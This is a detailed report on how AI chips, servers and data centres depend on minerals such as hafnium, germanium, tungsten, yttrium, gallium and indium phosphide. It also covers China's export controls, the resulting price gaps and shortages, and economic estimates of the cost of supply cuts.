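capacitance per unit of area = *k* × ε₀ / thickness

Here ε₀ is a physical constant and *k* depends on the material. Silicon dioxide has a *k* of 3.9. By the mid-2000s chipmakers had thinned the silicon dioxide layer to about 1.2 nanometres, a few atoms thick, and current was leaking through it. Hafnium oxide has a *k* of around 20, so a film five times as thick gives the same control with much less leakage. Intel began selling chips with hafnium insulation in 2007, and leading-edge processors still use it.

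Chips use very little hafnium. A 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide over an entire 8-square-centimetre chip would weigh about 16 micrograms, so one gram would cover some 60,000 chips. Zirconium oxide has similar chemistry and is already used in memory chips, but a processor maker would have to redesign and requalify its transistors to use it. Hafnium is a by-product of purifying zirconium for nuclear reactors, and France and the United States are leading producers. Hafnium does not appear in China's mineral notices.

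Germanium also goes into leading-edge chips, though fibre and lenses consume far more of it. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so a silicon-germanium alloy squeezes the neighbouring silicon, which lets current flow faster through some transistors. In the newest designs, factories also stack alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch the alloy away to leave very thin silicon sheets. The germanium arrives as germane gas, which Tolcin lists among the products made from germanium compounds. Germanium has no established substitute in these layers.

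Tungsten connects the transistors to the wiring above them. The factory etches a narrow hole, fills the chamber with tungsten hexafluoride gas and adds hydrogen:

WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

Solid tungsten grows on the sides and bottom of the contact hole, whereas metal sprayed from above would tend to block the opening before the hole is filled. Tungsten also tolerates heat and, unlike copper, does not readily spread into silicon. Several metals can replace it in some contacts. Memory makers have begun to adopt molybdenum, and Intel has used cobalt. But China requires export licenses for some forms of tungsten and molybdenum, and Congo limits cobalt exports, so a chipmaker that switched to either metal would still face export restrictions.

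Most of the wiring in a chip is copper, which tends to drift into the surrounding insulation. To prevent this, factories line each copper wire with a few nanometres of tantalum or tantalum nitride. A machine bombards a disc of tantalum, called a sputtering target, and the atoms it knocks loose settle on the wafer. Cobalt and ruthenium have replaced part of this lining in advanced chips, but tantalum is still hard to replace completely. China processes some of the world's tantalum but has not included it in the mineral notices.

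### Fluorine chemicals

Chipmakers use fluorine compounds to etch silicon in plasma, coat wafers with tungsten and clean deposits out of the chambers. They also use hydrofluoric acid to dissolve silicon dioxide, which most other acids barely affect.

Most of it starts as fluorspar, a mineral that China mines more of than any other country. Chemical plants treat it with sulphuric acid:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → CaSO₄ + 2HF

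Other companies then purify the acid until it contains almost no metal, and this stage has its own chokepoint. In 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for South Korea on three chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride. Japan's leverage came from its purification plants, since it has little fluorspar of its own. Taiwan is now another important supplier. *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* (Zafar, 2026) describes Formosa Daikin as the dominant company in the market.

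A factory can replace particular fluorine chemicals, but none of the alternatives covers all of these jobs. The US government is funding a search for substitutes, which suggests that good ones are still missing. In June 2026 it awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI to design materials, in return for a minority stake and royalties. SandboxAQ is to look for magnets made without Chinese rare earths and for substitutes for PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds (Stan 2026, *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*).

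### Magnets and lenses in the machines

The machine that projects patterns onto a wafer has to throw the wafer sideways, stop it within a few nanometres and do it again many times a minute. Electric motors with rare earth magnets provide the push. The force on a wire in a magnetic field is

force = field strength × current × wire length

and the wire's heat rises with the square of the current. If the magnets are twice as strong, the motor needs half the current and gives off a quarter of the heat. That matters because even slight warming makes parts expand and puts the pattern in the wrong place.

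The strongest magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron, with dysprosium or terbium added if they must stay magnetic at higher temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. Samarium-cobalt magnets perform better than ferrite, but China requires export licenses for samarium too. China also makes most of the world's rare earth magnets. Machines need new magnets only when they are built or repaired, so a shortage would delay new factories long before it stopped existing ones.

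Germanium is also used in the lenses of carbon dioxide lasers. In the Korean newspaper ETNews, 권동준 (2026), in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*, lists the lasers' uses as cutting wafers, drilling holes in circuit boards, marking, and generating extreme ultraviolet light. The most advanced chips require this light, which is emitted by hot tin after the laser vaporises droplets of the metal. Ordinary glass absorbs the laser's infrared beam, but germanium lets it through. Zinc selenide, a common material for such lenses, does too, and Tolcin adds that glasses called chalcogenides can replace germanium in some infrared uses. Laser makers therefore have alternatives, although a new lens material requires new designs and tests.

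### Are AI chips "made of rare earths"?

Rare earths are not a main ingredient of chips, although people often say they are. A finished chip contains silicon, copper and thin layers of other materials. The only rare earth likely to be in it is a trace of lanthanum, which some manufacturers add to the hafnium insulation to adjust the voltage at which a transistor switches. Chip factories also use cerium in polishing slurry, yttrium on the walls of processing chambers and rare-earth magnets in their machines, but these do not become part of the chip.

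Much of the confusion comes from using "rare earths" to mean all critical minerals. Gallium, germanium, indium and tungsten are not rare earths. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) examines nine materials or groups of materials for AI. Rare earths are one of the nine, and the others include copper, palladium and high-purity alumina.

China's suspended October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods set a threshold for Chinese rare earths of 0.1% of a product's value. An AI processor selling for $30,000 would have needed $30 worth to reach it, and a trace of lanthanum costs far less than a cent. The bigger threat to chipmakers was the package's case-by-case review, which could have delayed supplies of the yttrium and magnets their factories rely on.

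### Capacitors and power supplies

A large AI processor can use 1,000 watts at less than 1 volt. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so more than 1,000 amperes flow into a chip a few centimetres across. The current can jump within nanoseconds when the processor starts a calculation, which is faster than the power supply can respond. Capacitors next to the chip store a little charge and release it while the supply adjusts.

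Capacitors need a large area of thin insulator in a small space. In a tantalum capacitor, manufacturers fuse tantalum powder into a porous block and grow an insulating oxide film over its internal surface. In a ceramic capacitor, they alternate hundreds of layers of barium titanate with sheets of nickel. A server contains thousands of these cheap parts. Small additions of dysprosium, yttrium or holmium make the ceramic last longer, so the supply of ceramic capacitors can depend on Chinese export licences.

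Ceramic and aluminium-polymer capacitors can replace many tantalum ones if the board has room. The rare earth additives in ceramic capacitors are harder to avoid. Manufacturers can sometimes swap one additive for another, but China requires export licences for dysprosium and yttrium, and its suspended notices cover holmium.

Before electricity reaches the processor, a chain of converters lowers its voltage by switching the current on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second. GAO's *Critical Minerals* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, describes gallium nitride as a leading material for certain uses in AI data centres because it handles high voltages and large amounts of power efficiently. Its bandgap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, is 3.4 electronvolts, compared with about 1.1 in silicon. This wider bandgap allows a thinner layer to block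 the same voltage, which reduces resistance when the switch is on.

Raising the efficiency of a server rack's power equipment from 96% to 98% cuts the heat it wastes by more than half. To deliver 100 kilowatts at 96% efficiency, the equipment draws 104.2 kilowatts and loses 4.2 as heat. At 98%, it loses 2.0 kilowatts.

Gallium nitride has viable substitutes. Silicon carbide tolerates higher voltages, though GAO notes that gallium nitride switches more efficiently. Plain silicon also works, but the equipment is bulkier and produces more waste heat. Doing without gallium nitride would therefore raise a data centre's electricity and cooling bills, whereas a chip factory could not make its current processors without hafnium. Materials that might match or beat gallium nitride, such as diamond and boron nitride, are probably more than ten years away, according to GAO.

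A gallium nitride power chip needs very little gallium, because manufacturers usually grow the gallium nitride as a film on silicon. A 5-micrometre film on a 200-millimetre wafer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium.

### Lasers and fibre

The largest AI models run on thousands of processors that constantly exchange data. Copper cables can carry this data for a metre or two, and Nvidia uses them inside its 72-processor racks. Over longer distances the signal fades too much, so data centres use optical modules, in which a laser turns the electrical signal into light and a detector at the far end turns it back.

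Silicon makes a poor laser because an electron in it has to change momentum as well as energy to emit light, and usually it produces heat instead. Materials with a direct bandgap, such as indium phosphide, do not have this problem. Of the three main platforms for optical circuits (indium phosphide, silicon and silicon nitride), only indium phosphide can both generate and guide light. Wallstreetcn's *磷化铟，再发预警* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, describes it as the only direct-bandgap material that can do both, but gallium arsenide can too.

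Indium phosphide's advantage over gallium arsenide is the colour of the light. A laser's wavelength depends on the bandgap of the layer that emits it:

wavelength in micrometres ≈ 1.24 / bandgap in electronvolts

Gallium arsenide has a bandgap of 1.42 electronvolts, so it emits light at a wavelength of about 0.87 micrometres. Gallium arsenide lasers are cheap and are used for links of up to about 100 metres. Glass fibre carries light much further at 1.31 or 1.55 micrometres. To make lasers for those wavelengths, manufacturers grow alloy layers on an indium phosphide wafer, whose atomic spacing matches that of the alloys.

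According to Schnebele, indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in infrared lasers at some wavelengths. Gallium arsenide can rarely replace indium phosphide for longer links. In the Reuters report *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, Chen and Mo (2026) write that indium phosphide has no substitute in the optical technology that data centres are turning to. Silicon photonics still needs a laser made from another material, although the rest of the optical circuit is built in silicon.

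Indium phosphide wafers are difficult to make. According to Wallstreetcn, producers melt very pure indium at about 1,062°C and combine it with phosphorus vapour under pressure. They then melt the compound again and pull a single crystal from it under a layer of boron oxide, which stops the phosphorus from boiling off. Finally, they slice the crystal with diamond, then polish and clean the slices.

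Chen and Mo report that two companies, AXT of the United States and Sumitomo Electric of Japan, make almost 80% of indium phosphide (InP) wafers, and that Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes around 10%. Wang (2026), in *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers for AI data centers*, puts China's share at only about 10%, although the country produces over 70% of the world's primary indium. These figures are consistent if Wang counts only Chinese-owned companies. AXT makes most of its wafers in China, so Chinese export licences cover much more than 10% of the supply.

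The licences also affect laser makers that buy Japanese wafers. Zhou points out in *The Material Crunch* that the February 2025 controls include trimethylindium and triethylindium. Manufacturers use these compounds to grow the light-emitting layers on top of the wafer.

Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the fibre's glass core so that light travels slightly slower there than in the surrounding glass. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle then reflects back into the core. A typical speed difference of about 0.35% traps any ray within roughly 5 degrees of the fibre's axis.

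The IEA is mostly right that germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fibre, but some cables do without it. Some undersea cables have a core of pure silica, with fluorine in the outer glass to create the same difference in refractive index. Microsoft has also installed fibre with a hollow core. Both cost more than ordinary fibre, and manufacturers could not quickly make enough of either to replace it.

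The electronics at each end of the fibre also have to be fast. According to GAO, they may use chips made of silicon-germanium or indium phosphide because electrons move quickly through these materials. On long routes between data centres, amplifiers use fibre containing erbium, one of the five rare earths in China's suspended package of export controls.

### Disk drives and fans

Data centres keep much of their bulk data on hard disks. A rare earth magnet in each drive helps swing the arm that reads the disk, and its strength lets the arm move quickly in a thin case. Solid-state drives don't need the magnet but cost more for the same storage. Drive magnets run fairly cool, so they usually need little dysprosium or terbium, and magnets with neither would normally fall outside the April 2025 controls.

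Cooling depends less on rare earths than some accounts suggest. Many small fans use cheap ferrite magnets, and the larger motors that move air and water around a data centre may use either rare earth magnets or none. *Raw Materials & Industrial Inputs*, from the anonymous website The Machine Behind AI, overstates their use by putting rare earth magnets in "every cooling fan". *Financing the Next Critical Minerals Frontier* (2026) makes the narrower claim that high-performance magnets support cooling, among other systems.

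### The materials compared

The table separates materials needed to make leading-edge chips from those needed only elsewhere in a server or data centre. "Controlled" means that a Chinese export-control notice issued since 2023 names the material or some form of it, and is in force.

| Material | Needed to make leading-edge chips? | Main uses | Substitutes | Leading refiners or processors | Controlled by China? |
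|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Yes | Wafers | None | Germany, United States, Japan for chip-grade material | No |
| Cerium | Yes | Polishing | Silica, with less speed and control | China | No |
| Yttrium | Yes | Etch chamber coatings | Alumina in less exposed parts | China | Yes |
| Hafnium | Yes | Transistor insulation | None ready for leading-edge processors | France, United States | No |
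| Tungsten | Yes | Contacts | Molybdenum or cobalt in some designs | China | Yes |
| Tantalum | Yes | Lining of copper wires, capacitors | Partial in chips, good for many capacitors | Several countries, including China | No |
| Fluorine | Yes | Etching, cleaning, tungsten gas | Only for particular chemicals | China for fluorspar, Japan and Taiwan for pure acid | No |
| Germanium | Yes | Transistor layers, fibre, infrared lenses | Good for lenses, limited for fibre, none for transistor layers | China | Yes |
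| Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium | Yes, in the machines | Motors, disk drives | Weaker or bulkier magnets | China | Dysprosium and terbium only |
| Gallium | No | Power chips, short-range lasers | Silicon or silicon carbide for power | China | Yes |
| Indium | No | Long-range lasers and detectors, solder | None for most long-range lasers | China, South Korea | Yes |

A factory that lost any of the first nine materials would eventually have to stop or change its process. A processor can be made without gallium or indium, although the two get much of the attention. A large AI system still needs indium phosphide to exchange data between its thousands of processors, which are of limited use otherwise.

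The IEA ranks gallium, magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, germanium, tellurium and cobalt among the riskiest materials. Its ranking covers energy, defence and high technology together, so it is not a good guide to chips alone. Graphite and cobalt, for example, score highly partly because they are used in batteries.

### Why chipmakers rarely change materials

The experts GAO interviewed said that the industry's research aims at faster, smaller and more powerful chips, and that concerns about mineral supply had not changed this, even after China's export controls on gallium and germanium. But one industry group said that companies were starting to face supply risks.

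Paying ten times as much for a few micrograms of metal costs a chipmaker little compared with switching to another material. A chip factory can cost more than $15 billion, and its most advanced patterning machines up to $400 million each. Engineers tune the whole process to particular materials at particular purities. Changing one film can alter how the next one sticks, etches or conducts, so the company has to test the entire sequence again and may produce more faulty chips in the meantime.

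A substitute that works in a laboratory may not reach factories within the next two years. GAO expects new materials to take at least ten years to reduce America's dependence on gallium, germanium, arsenic and indium. Faster changes will come from alternatives that manufacturers already know how to use, such as alumina in chipmaking chambers or silicon carbide in power supplies.

### Growing demand from AI

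The evidence that AI is raising demand is strongest for indium phosphide. In March 2026 Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, two American makers of optical components. Together they hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Coherent said in May that it was doubling its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and would more than double it again by the end of 2027. An analyst quoted by Chen and Mo said Lumentum had sold all its output through 2028 despite quadrupling production.

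Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, reported in August that buyers were signing long-term contracts to reserve indium phosphide (InP) wafers, even though suppliers said China had recently eased some of its controls. Customers are therefore committing money, so the evidence of strong demand doesn't come only from companies that sell to AI data centres and have a reason to advertise it. Demand would probably have strained this market even if no export licences had been required. In late November Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described supply as tightly constrained.

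Faster optical modules are one cause of the rising demand for indium phosphide. Wallstreetcn explains that a module carrying 800 gigabits a second typically has four optical channels and a 1.6-terabit module has eight, each usually with its own laser and detector, so indium phosphide use per module nearly doubles. But the faster module also carries twice as much data, so the amount per gigabit hardly changes. The claim applies best to modules with four faster channels and a laser for each, because many 800-gigabit modules already have eight slower channels and some silicon photonics modules share a laser between channels. Demand is growing mainly because data centres are moving much more data.

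The same article cites a forecast by Yole, a market research firm, that sales of optical modules will grow from about $10 billion in 2021 to $112 billion in 2031, or around 35% a year. Growth between those two figures is actually about 27% a year, so the higher rate presumably applies only to the last five years. Either rate would be very fast for a component this hard to make.

None of this requires much indium. A 6-inch wafer weighs about 55 grams and sells for about $5,000. It contains about 44 grams of indium, worth roughly $17 at 2025 prices. Yunnan Germanium, a Chinese producer, is expanding its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. Even if all were 6-inch, they would contain about 20 tonnes of indium, under 2% of the 1,100 tonnes that refiners produced worldwide in 2025. *Indium* (Crangle, 2026) reports that most indium goes into screens and estimates that American consumption was 220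 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. Opening another indium refinery would do little for AI data centres unless somebody also built more crystal-growing plants.

Data-centre power equipment is clearly moving toward designs that suit gallium nitride and silicon carbide, but the effect on demand for minerals is harder to measure. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would move data centres to one such design, 800-volt direct current, to supply racks using up to a megawatt. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that AI-driven shortages had spread to components and that power-chip makers including Infineon and Texas Instruments had raised prices (Chen, *Beyond GPUs*). Most power chips are silicon, though, so their higher prices are little evidence of greater demand for gallium.

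American gallium consumption has barely changed. Schnebele gives 19,000 kilograms for 2025, compared with 18,700 in 2024 and 19,700 in 2022. These figures exclude gallium in imported chips, and much of the world's AI hardware comes from Asia. Still, they suggest that AI has not yet transformed the gallium market.

American tantalum consumption rose by 58% in 2025 to an estimated 890 tonnes, according to USGS's *Tantalum* (2026). USGS's *Tantalum* (2025) had predicted that new American chip factories would need more of it for capacitors and sputtering targets. But USGS calculates this figure mainly from trade, and imports rose while exports fell, so part of the increase could be stockpiling by companies. Aircraft engines also use tantalum.

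AI is only one of several pressures on the prices of materials used in chip factories. Zafar links rising hydrofluoric acid prices to AI chips and reports that analysts expect chip packaging to add to demand through 2027. In DigiTimes, Chen (*Semiconductor material prices surge*) attributes price increases for several factory materials to demand for advanced chips and packaging, war in the Middle East, and China's mineral controls. Nobody can tell from the price increases alone how much each factor contributed.

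A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, so a million of them would need about 17,000 wafers if every chip worked. The biggest factories process over 100,000 wafers a month. Faulty chips raise the number of wafers needed, and the memory stacked beside each processor takes many more. But chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers still account for much of the cerium slurry and yttrium coating that factories use.

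Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* estimates that whole data centres will need 10% or less of annual world production of nearly every material. A gigawatt of data centre capacity takes about 30 tonnes of silicon, compared with 5,500 tonnes for a gigawatt of solar panels. The firm concludes that data centres can probably outbid other industries for scarce materials. This is plausible for copper or tantalum, which trade fairly freely, but the highest bidder for yttrium or indium phosphide may still need an export licence from Beijing.

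## How a cut in mineral exports reaches chip and server makers

When Chinese officials refuse an export licence, the foreign factory waiting for the mineral usually keeps running for weeks or months, depending on its stock and how much supply it can still get.

### From a refused licence to lost output

A company's stock lasts for

days of cover = days of stock ÷ (share of normal use − share of normal supply)

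Suppose a firm that coats parts for chipmaking machines holds 90 days' worth of yttrium oxide, and its supply falls to 40% of what it uses. Each day it draws 0.6 of a day's worth from its stock, which lasts 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 days if its use doesn't change. If the firm immediately cuts its use by 20%, the stock lasts 225 days.

Meanwhile, the firm looks for more of the metal on the spot market, where traders sell single lots for prompt delivery. Other firms are doing the same, and some that still have enough buy extra in case their supply is cut next. Spot markets for minor metals are small, so a few anxious buyers can multiply the price.

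Suppliers then start to ration, and small buyers can go without while large ones still get deliveries. In February 2026, executives at two North American coating companies told Reuters that a lack of yttrium had forced them to pause some production, as 王 recounts. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers, and turned away smaller and overseas ones. The other ran out and stopped selling some products that contain yttrium oxide.

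The firm can also change its supplier or its material, but its customers have to test and approve the change, a process the industry calls requalification. Yttrium oxide from another refinery may have different impurities or grain sizes. The machine maker has to check how the new coating wears, and the chipmaker has to check that it doesn't shed particles onto wafers. If this takes a year, the firm in the example runs out of stock on day 150 and works at 40% of normal output until day 365, losing the equivalent of 129 days' production. To avoid any loss, it would have needed 219 days of stock.

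A chip factory is several steps further down the supply chain, after powder makers, coating firms and equipment companies, each of which may hold its own stocks. These stocks delay the shortage but also make it harder to notice, because a chipmaker may not know that its supplier's supplier has three weeks of material left.

### Price and absence

A higher mineral price raises the cost of a finished part by

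increase in part's cost = mineral's share of cost × increase in mineral's price

If a mineral makes up 0.5% of a part's cost and the mineral's price triples, the part costs 1% more to make, or $10 more for a part that cost $1,000. But if the company cannot get the mineral, it cannot make the part at all. Most chip and server makers are therefore at greater risk from a shortage than from a price increase.

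But a mineral whose price rises 174-fold, as yttrium's did in Europe between the end of 2024 and September 2026, would add about 87% to the cost of the part in this example. Price increases also matter more near the start of the supply chain. Tungsten powder accounts for more than 60% of the cost of making tungsten hexafluoride, the gas that chip factories use to deposit tungsten, according to a broker's note cited by Ma (2026) in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* If the powder triples in price, the gas costs at least 120% more to make. The increase is still trivial compared with the price of a processor that sells for thousands of dollars.

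### Why high prices bring out little gallium or germanium

The supply of by-products such as gallium and germanium responds weakly to higher prices. Suppose a zinc smelter sells 100,000 tonnes of zinc a year at $3,000 a tonne, and 5 tonnes of germanium at $1,500 a kilogram. It earns $300 million from zinc and $7.5 million from germanium. If the germanium price doubles, the smelter gains as much as it would from a 2.5% rise in the zinc price, which is too little to justify mining and smelting much more zinc ore.

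The owner could instead recover more of the germanium already in the ore, which requires new equipment. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) give a cost of $150 million for a proposed plant that would recover both gallium and germanium at a zinc smelter in Tennessee. They also estimate that if the price doubles, short-run supply rises by about 32% for gallium and 61% for germanium, as long as producers have spare capacity.

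Lenders add to the delay because a buyer's willingness to pay a huge premium today is a poor guide to what a refinery will earn when it opens several years later. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026), by Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott, makes a similar argument about rare earths: "Higher prices cannot quickly resolve this concentration." Sprott sells funds that invest in miners, so it has an interest in long-term price guarantees, but the point about lenders holds anyway.

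### Prices inside and outside China

In 2026, metal prices abroad exceeded Chinese prices by much more than freight and tax. If metal could leave China freely, traders would buy it there and sell it abroad until the gaps were little more than those costs.

| Material | Price outside China as a multiple of the Chinese price | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 5 in Europe | 2026, IEA |
| Gallium | 12 | November 2026, 王 |
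| Germanium | Almost 3 in Europe | 2026, IEA |
| Yttrium oxide | About 125 in Europe | November 2026, 王 |
| Yttrium oxide | About 185 in North America | November 2026, *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* |
| Dysprosium | 20 | November 2026, 王 |
| Terbium | 8 | November 2026, 王 |

The price gap for gallium seems to have more than doubled during 2026, although the two figures come from different sources and may not be based on identical grades. A twelvefold gap is equivalent to an export tax of 1,100%.

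Yttrium's price has risen the most. In September 2026 it cost $1,087 a kilogram in Europe, about 174 times its price at the end of 2024 (吳, 2026, *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*). That implies a price of around $6 before the controls, which is less than yttrium costs inside China now. Almost all of the increase has therefore happened outside China, as one would expect if the export controls caused it, since a worldwide surge in demand would have raised Chinese prices too.

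The price of germanium rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, according to figures from the price agency Fastmarkets that the Financial Times published.

Quoted prices can exaggerate what factories pay, because they come from a few urgent purchases and many buyers still have older contracts. Japan's customs figures are better evidence because they cover all imports. The average import price of yttrium oxide in September was 64 times the price a year earlier, so Japanese companies were paying prices this high.

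### Rerouting through other countries

Price gaps this wide give traders a strong reason to send Chinese metal through a third country. The best-documented case is antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. China banned exports of it to the United States in December 2024, along with gallium and germanium. Reuters found in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Both countries had also become leading buyers of Chinese antimony, and neither mines or smelts enough of the metal to explain the trade.

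The evidence is weaker for gallium. American imports more than doubled in 2025, but Chinese customs recorded no direct shipments of the metal to the United States after June 2023. Since the ban, American buyers have relied more on Canada and Japan, which mostly sell recycled gallium, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). Some of the extra gallium was therefore probably reclaimed from factory scrap, although the figures don't rule out rerouting.

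China suspended the ban in November 2025, but three unnamed sources told Reuters that officials approved the first direct shipment only about a year later, around the time Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The shipment was less than a tonne, or under three weeks of American consumption. China's gallium exports to all countries also varied widely, from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to 3 kilograms in April 2026.

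Japan has replaced some of its missing yttrium. It imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, of which China reported sending only 18. 吳 names South Korea, the United States, Germany, Turkey and Estonia among the countries Japanese buyers have turned to. China has almost all the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so most of this yttrium presumably came from China at some point. Ramón Barúa, who runs the rare earth developer Aclara, thinks the material circulating abroad is probably stock from before the controls. If he is right, this source will run out.

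Fear of rerouting also holds back legal trade. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence, because they fear the customer will resell the metal to a restricted user. China sent about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, but none in May or June.

### The car plants that stopped in 2025

Carmakers went through the whole sequence in about two months. China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and for magnets containing them, on 4 April 2025. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets. On 26 May, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan, citing a parts shortage that press reports traced to the Chinese controls. In early June, CLEPA, the association of European car parts suppliers, said that several production lines and plants in Europe had shut down. Chinese officials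 had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications its members knew of.

Under the formula for days of cover, a factory that stops 52 days after a total cut-off had less than two months of stock, including parts already on their way. Carmakers keep stocks low to save money, and a car contains dozens of small motors, so a shortage of any one of them can delay the whole car.

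A chip factory is less likely to stop so quickly. It uses small amounts of most of the restricted minerals, so a year's supply costs little and takes up little space, and the magnets and coatings already in its machines keep working for a while. These stoppages are good evidence that licence delays can close factories, but weaker evidence of how long a chipmaker could keep running without new supplies.

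### What a gallium and germanium ban would cost

Nassar and colleagues, at the US Geological Survey, modelled what would happen to the American economy if China restricted its exports of gallium and germanium to the whole world for a year. They started from China's net exports in 2022, 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium, and removed between 10% and 100% of them. They then allowed for stocks and spare capacity outside China, and used past prices to estimate how buyers and producers would respond. For gallium, the remaining quantity and the new price fit

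remaining quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^−0.53

A complete ban would leave the world outside China with 39.5% less gallium, which implies a price about 2.6 times as high. For germanium, the quantity would fall by only 5.5% and the price would rise by 26%, because other countries produce more of it and hold larger stocks. Those stocks alone could replace 58% of China's germanium exports.

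The next step used tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another. The researchers assumed that American buyers would lose the same share of their metal as everyone else outside China. A computer then searched for the pattern of production closest to the original one that the remaining metal could support. The loss of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, came to:

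- $3.1 billion for gallium, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion
- $0.4 billion for germanium, with a range of $0.01 billion to $1.1 billion
- $3.4 billion for both together, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion

The gallium loss is about 0.013% of American GDP, and makers of semiconductors and related devices bear almost half of it. Higher prices account for 6% of the gallium loss and 2% of the germanium loss. The rest comes from goods that companies could no longer make. Nassar said in a USGS announcement that losing minerals worth a fraction of a chip's value "can add up to billions of dollars in losses across the economy".

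The estimate covers American imports of metals, compounds and wafers, but it leaves out the route that matters most for AI, which is the loss of devices that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to the United States. A ban that hurt factories in Taiwan or Japan could therefore cost American data centres a lot without appearing in the figures. The researchers also treated different forms of each metal as interchangeable, although a company that needs wafers can't use a stock of low-purity gallium. Their data are from 2021 and 2022, before most of the AI building boom.

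The forecast of a 26% rise in the germanium price already looks too low. China's exports fell by about 80% between the first nine months of 2023 and the same period of 2025, well short of a complete ban, yet the European price rose severalfold. Hoarding may explain part of the difference, and stocks outside China may have been smaller or harder to buy than the researchers assumed.

*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a broader model from the same agency. The model covers 84 mineral commodities and more than 1,200 possible disruptions. In each scenario involving China, U.S. net imports from China stop for a year, but supplies from other countries do not change.

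| Mineral | China restricts exports to everyone, 2024 model | The United States loses Chinese supply, 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.42 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.81 billion |
| Tungsten | Not modelled | $0.54 billion |
| Yttrium | Not modelled | $0.30 billion |
| Indium | Not modelled | $0.09 billion |

The two columns come from models that cover different events and use data from different years, so the second does not update the first. The difference between them does not show that gallium has become half as important.

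The low figure for indium shows why GDP is a poor guide to the effect on AI hardware. The indium phosphide lasers that connect AI processors have a small market, so losing them would barely reduce GDP, but a data centre with $10 billion worth of processors still needs them.

### Has any chip or server maker cut output?

No chip, optical or server maker appears to have said publicly that it cut output because it could not get a restricted mineral. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November 2026 that the yttrium shortage had not interrupted production, though it worried that prolonged controls would use up stocks. The reported damage is among suppliers further up the supply chain.

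Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chip equipment, said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China and might have to close the sales office it opened there in April. AXT, which makes indium phosphide wafers in China, said in January 2026 that it missed its revenue forecast because it received fewer export permits than expected. AXT had the material but could not ship it, which left its customers short.

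Taiwanese suppliers of optical technology, chip equipment and aerospace parts told Nikkei that Chinese customs procedures were delaying germanium, quartz and magnets, and some lost orders while they waited, according to Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication*. Delay alone can therefore lose a company business, but this doesn't show that production lines halted, since competitors may have filled the orders.

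The clearest threat to chip factories came from tungsten. In June 2026, Ma relayed a report by the Korean outlet The Elec that Central Glass and another Japanese producer planned to suspend production of tungsten hexafluoride in July as their stocks ran down. The producers had warned customers including Samsung and the South Korean chipmaker DB HiTek. By then the gas cost about $251 a kilogram, triple the price a year earlier. There is no public sign that Samsung or DB HiTek later reduced output.

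Companies have reasons to keep quiet about shortages, since admitting one worries investors and encourages suppliers to charge more. The largest loss that 王 mentions was at an unnamed American company with military and civilian businesses, which was losing hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue a month because it lacked Chinese rare earth licences. It is impossible to tell whether the company makes anything for data centres. Companies' silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody has cut production, but a long stoppage at a major chip factory would be hard to hide.

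### Minerals and the other limits on AI hardware

The number of AI servers that companies can put to work depends on whichever input is scarcest:

working servers = the smallest number that processors, memory, packaging, network links or electricity will support

In 2026, other shortages, such as memory and power, mostly limited chip and server makers more than minerals did, and extra gallium does not help a company that is waiting for memory. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the memory stacked beside AI processors, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 production. TSMC, which makes most AI processors, has struggled to expand capacity for the packaging that joins processor and memory. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that his problem was power,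 because he had chips he could not plug in. Neither Wei nor Nadella named minerals, though they were describing different companies' problems.

Rising material prices are weak evidence against this ranking, because Chen's list of chip materials that became more expensive in 2026 includes helium and silicon wafers, which China's mineral controls don't cover.

Indium phosphide is the main exception. Demand from AI had already made wafers scarce, and Chinese licences make that bottleneck worse.

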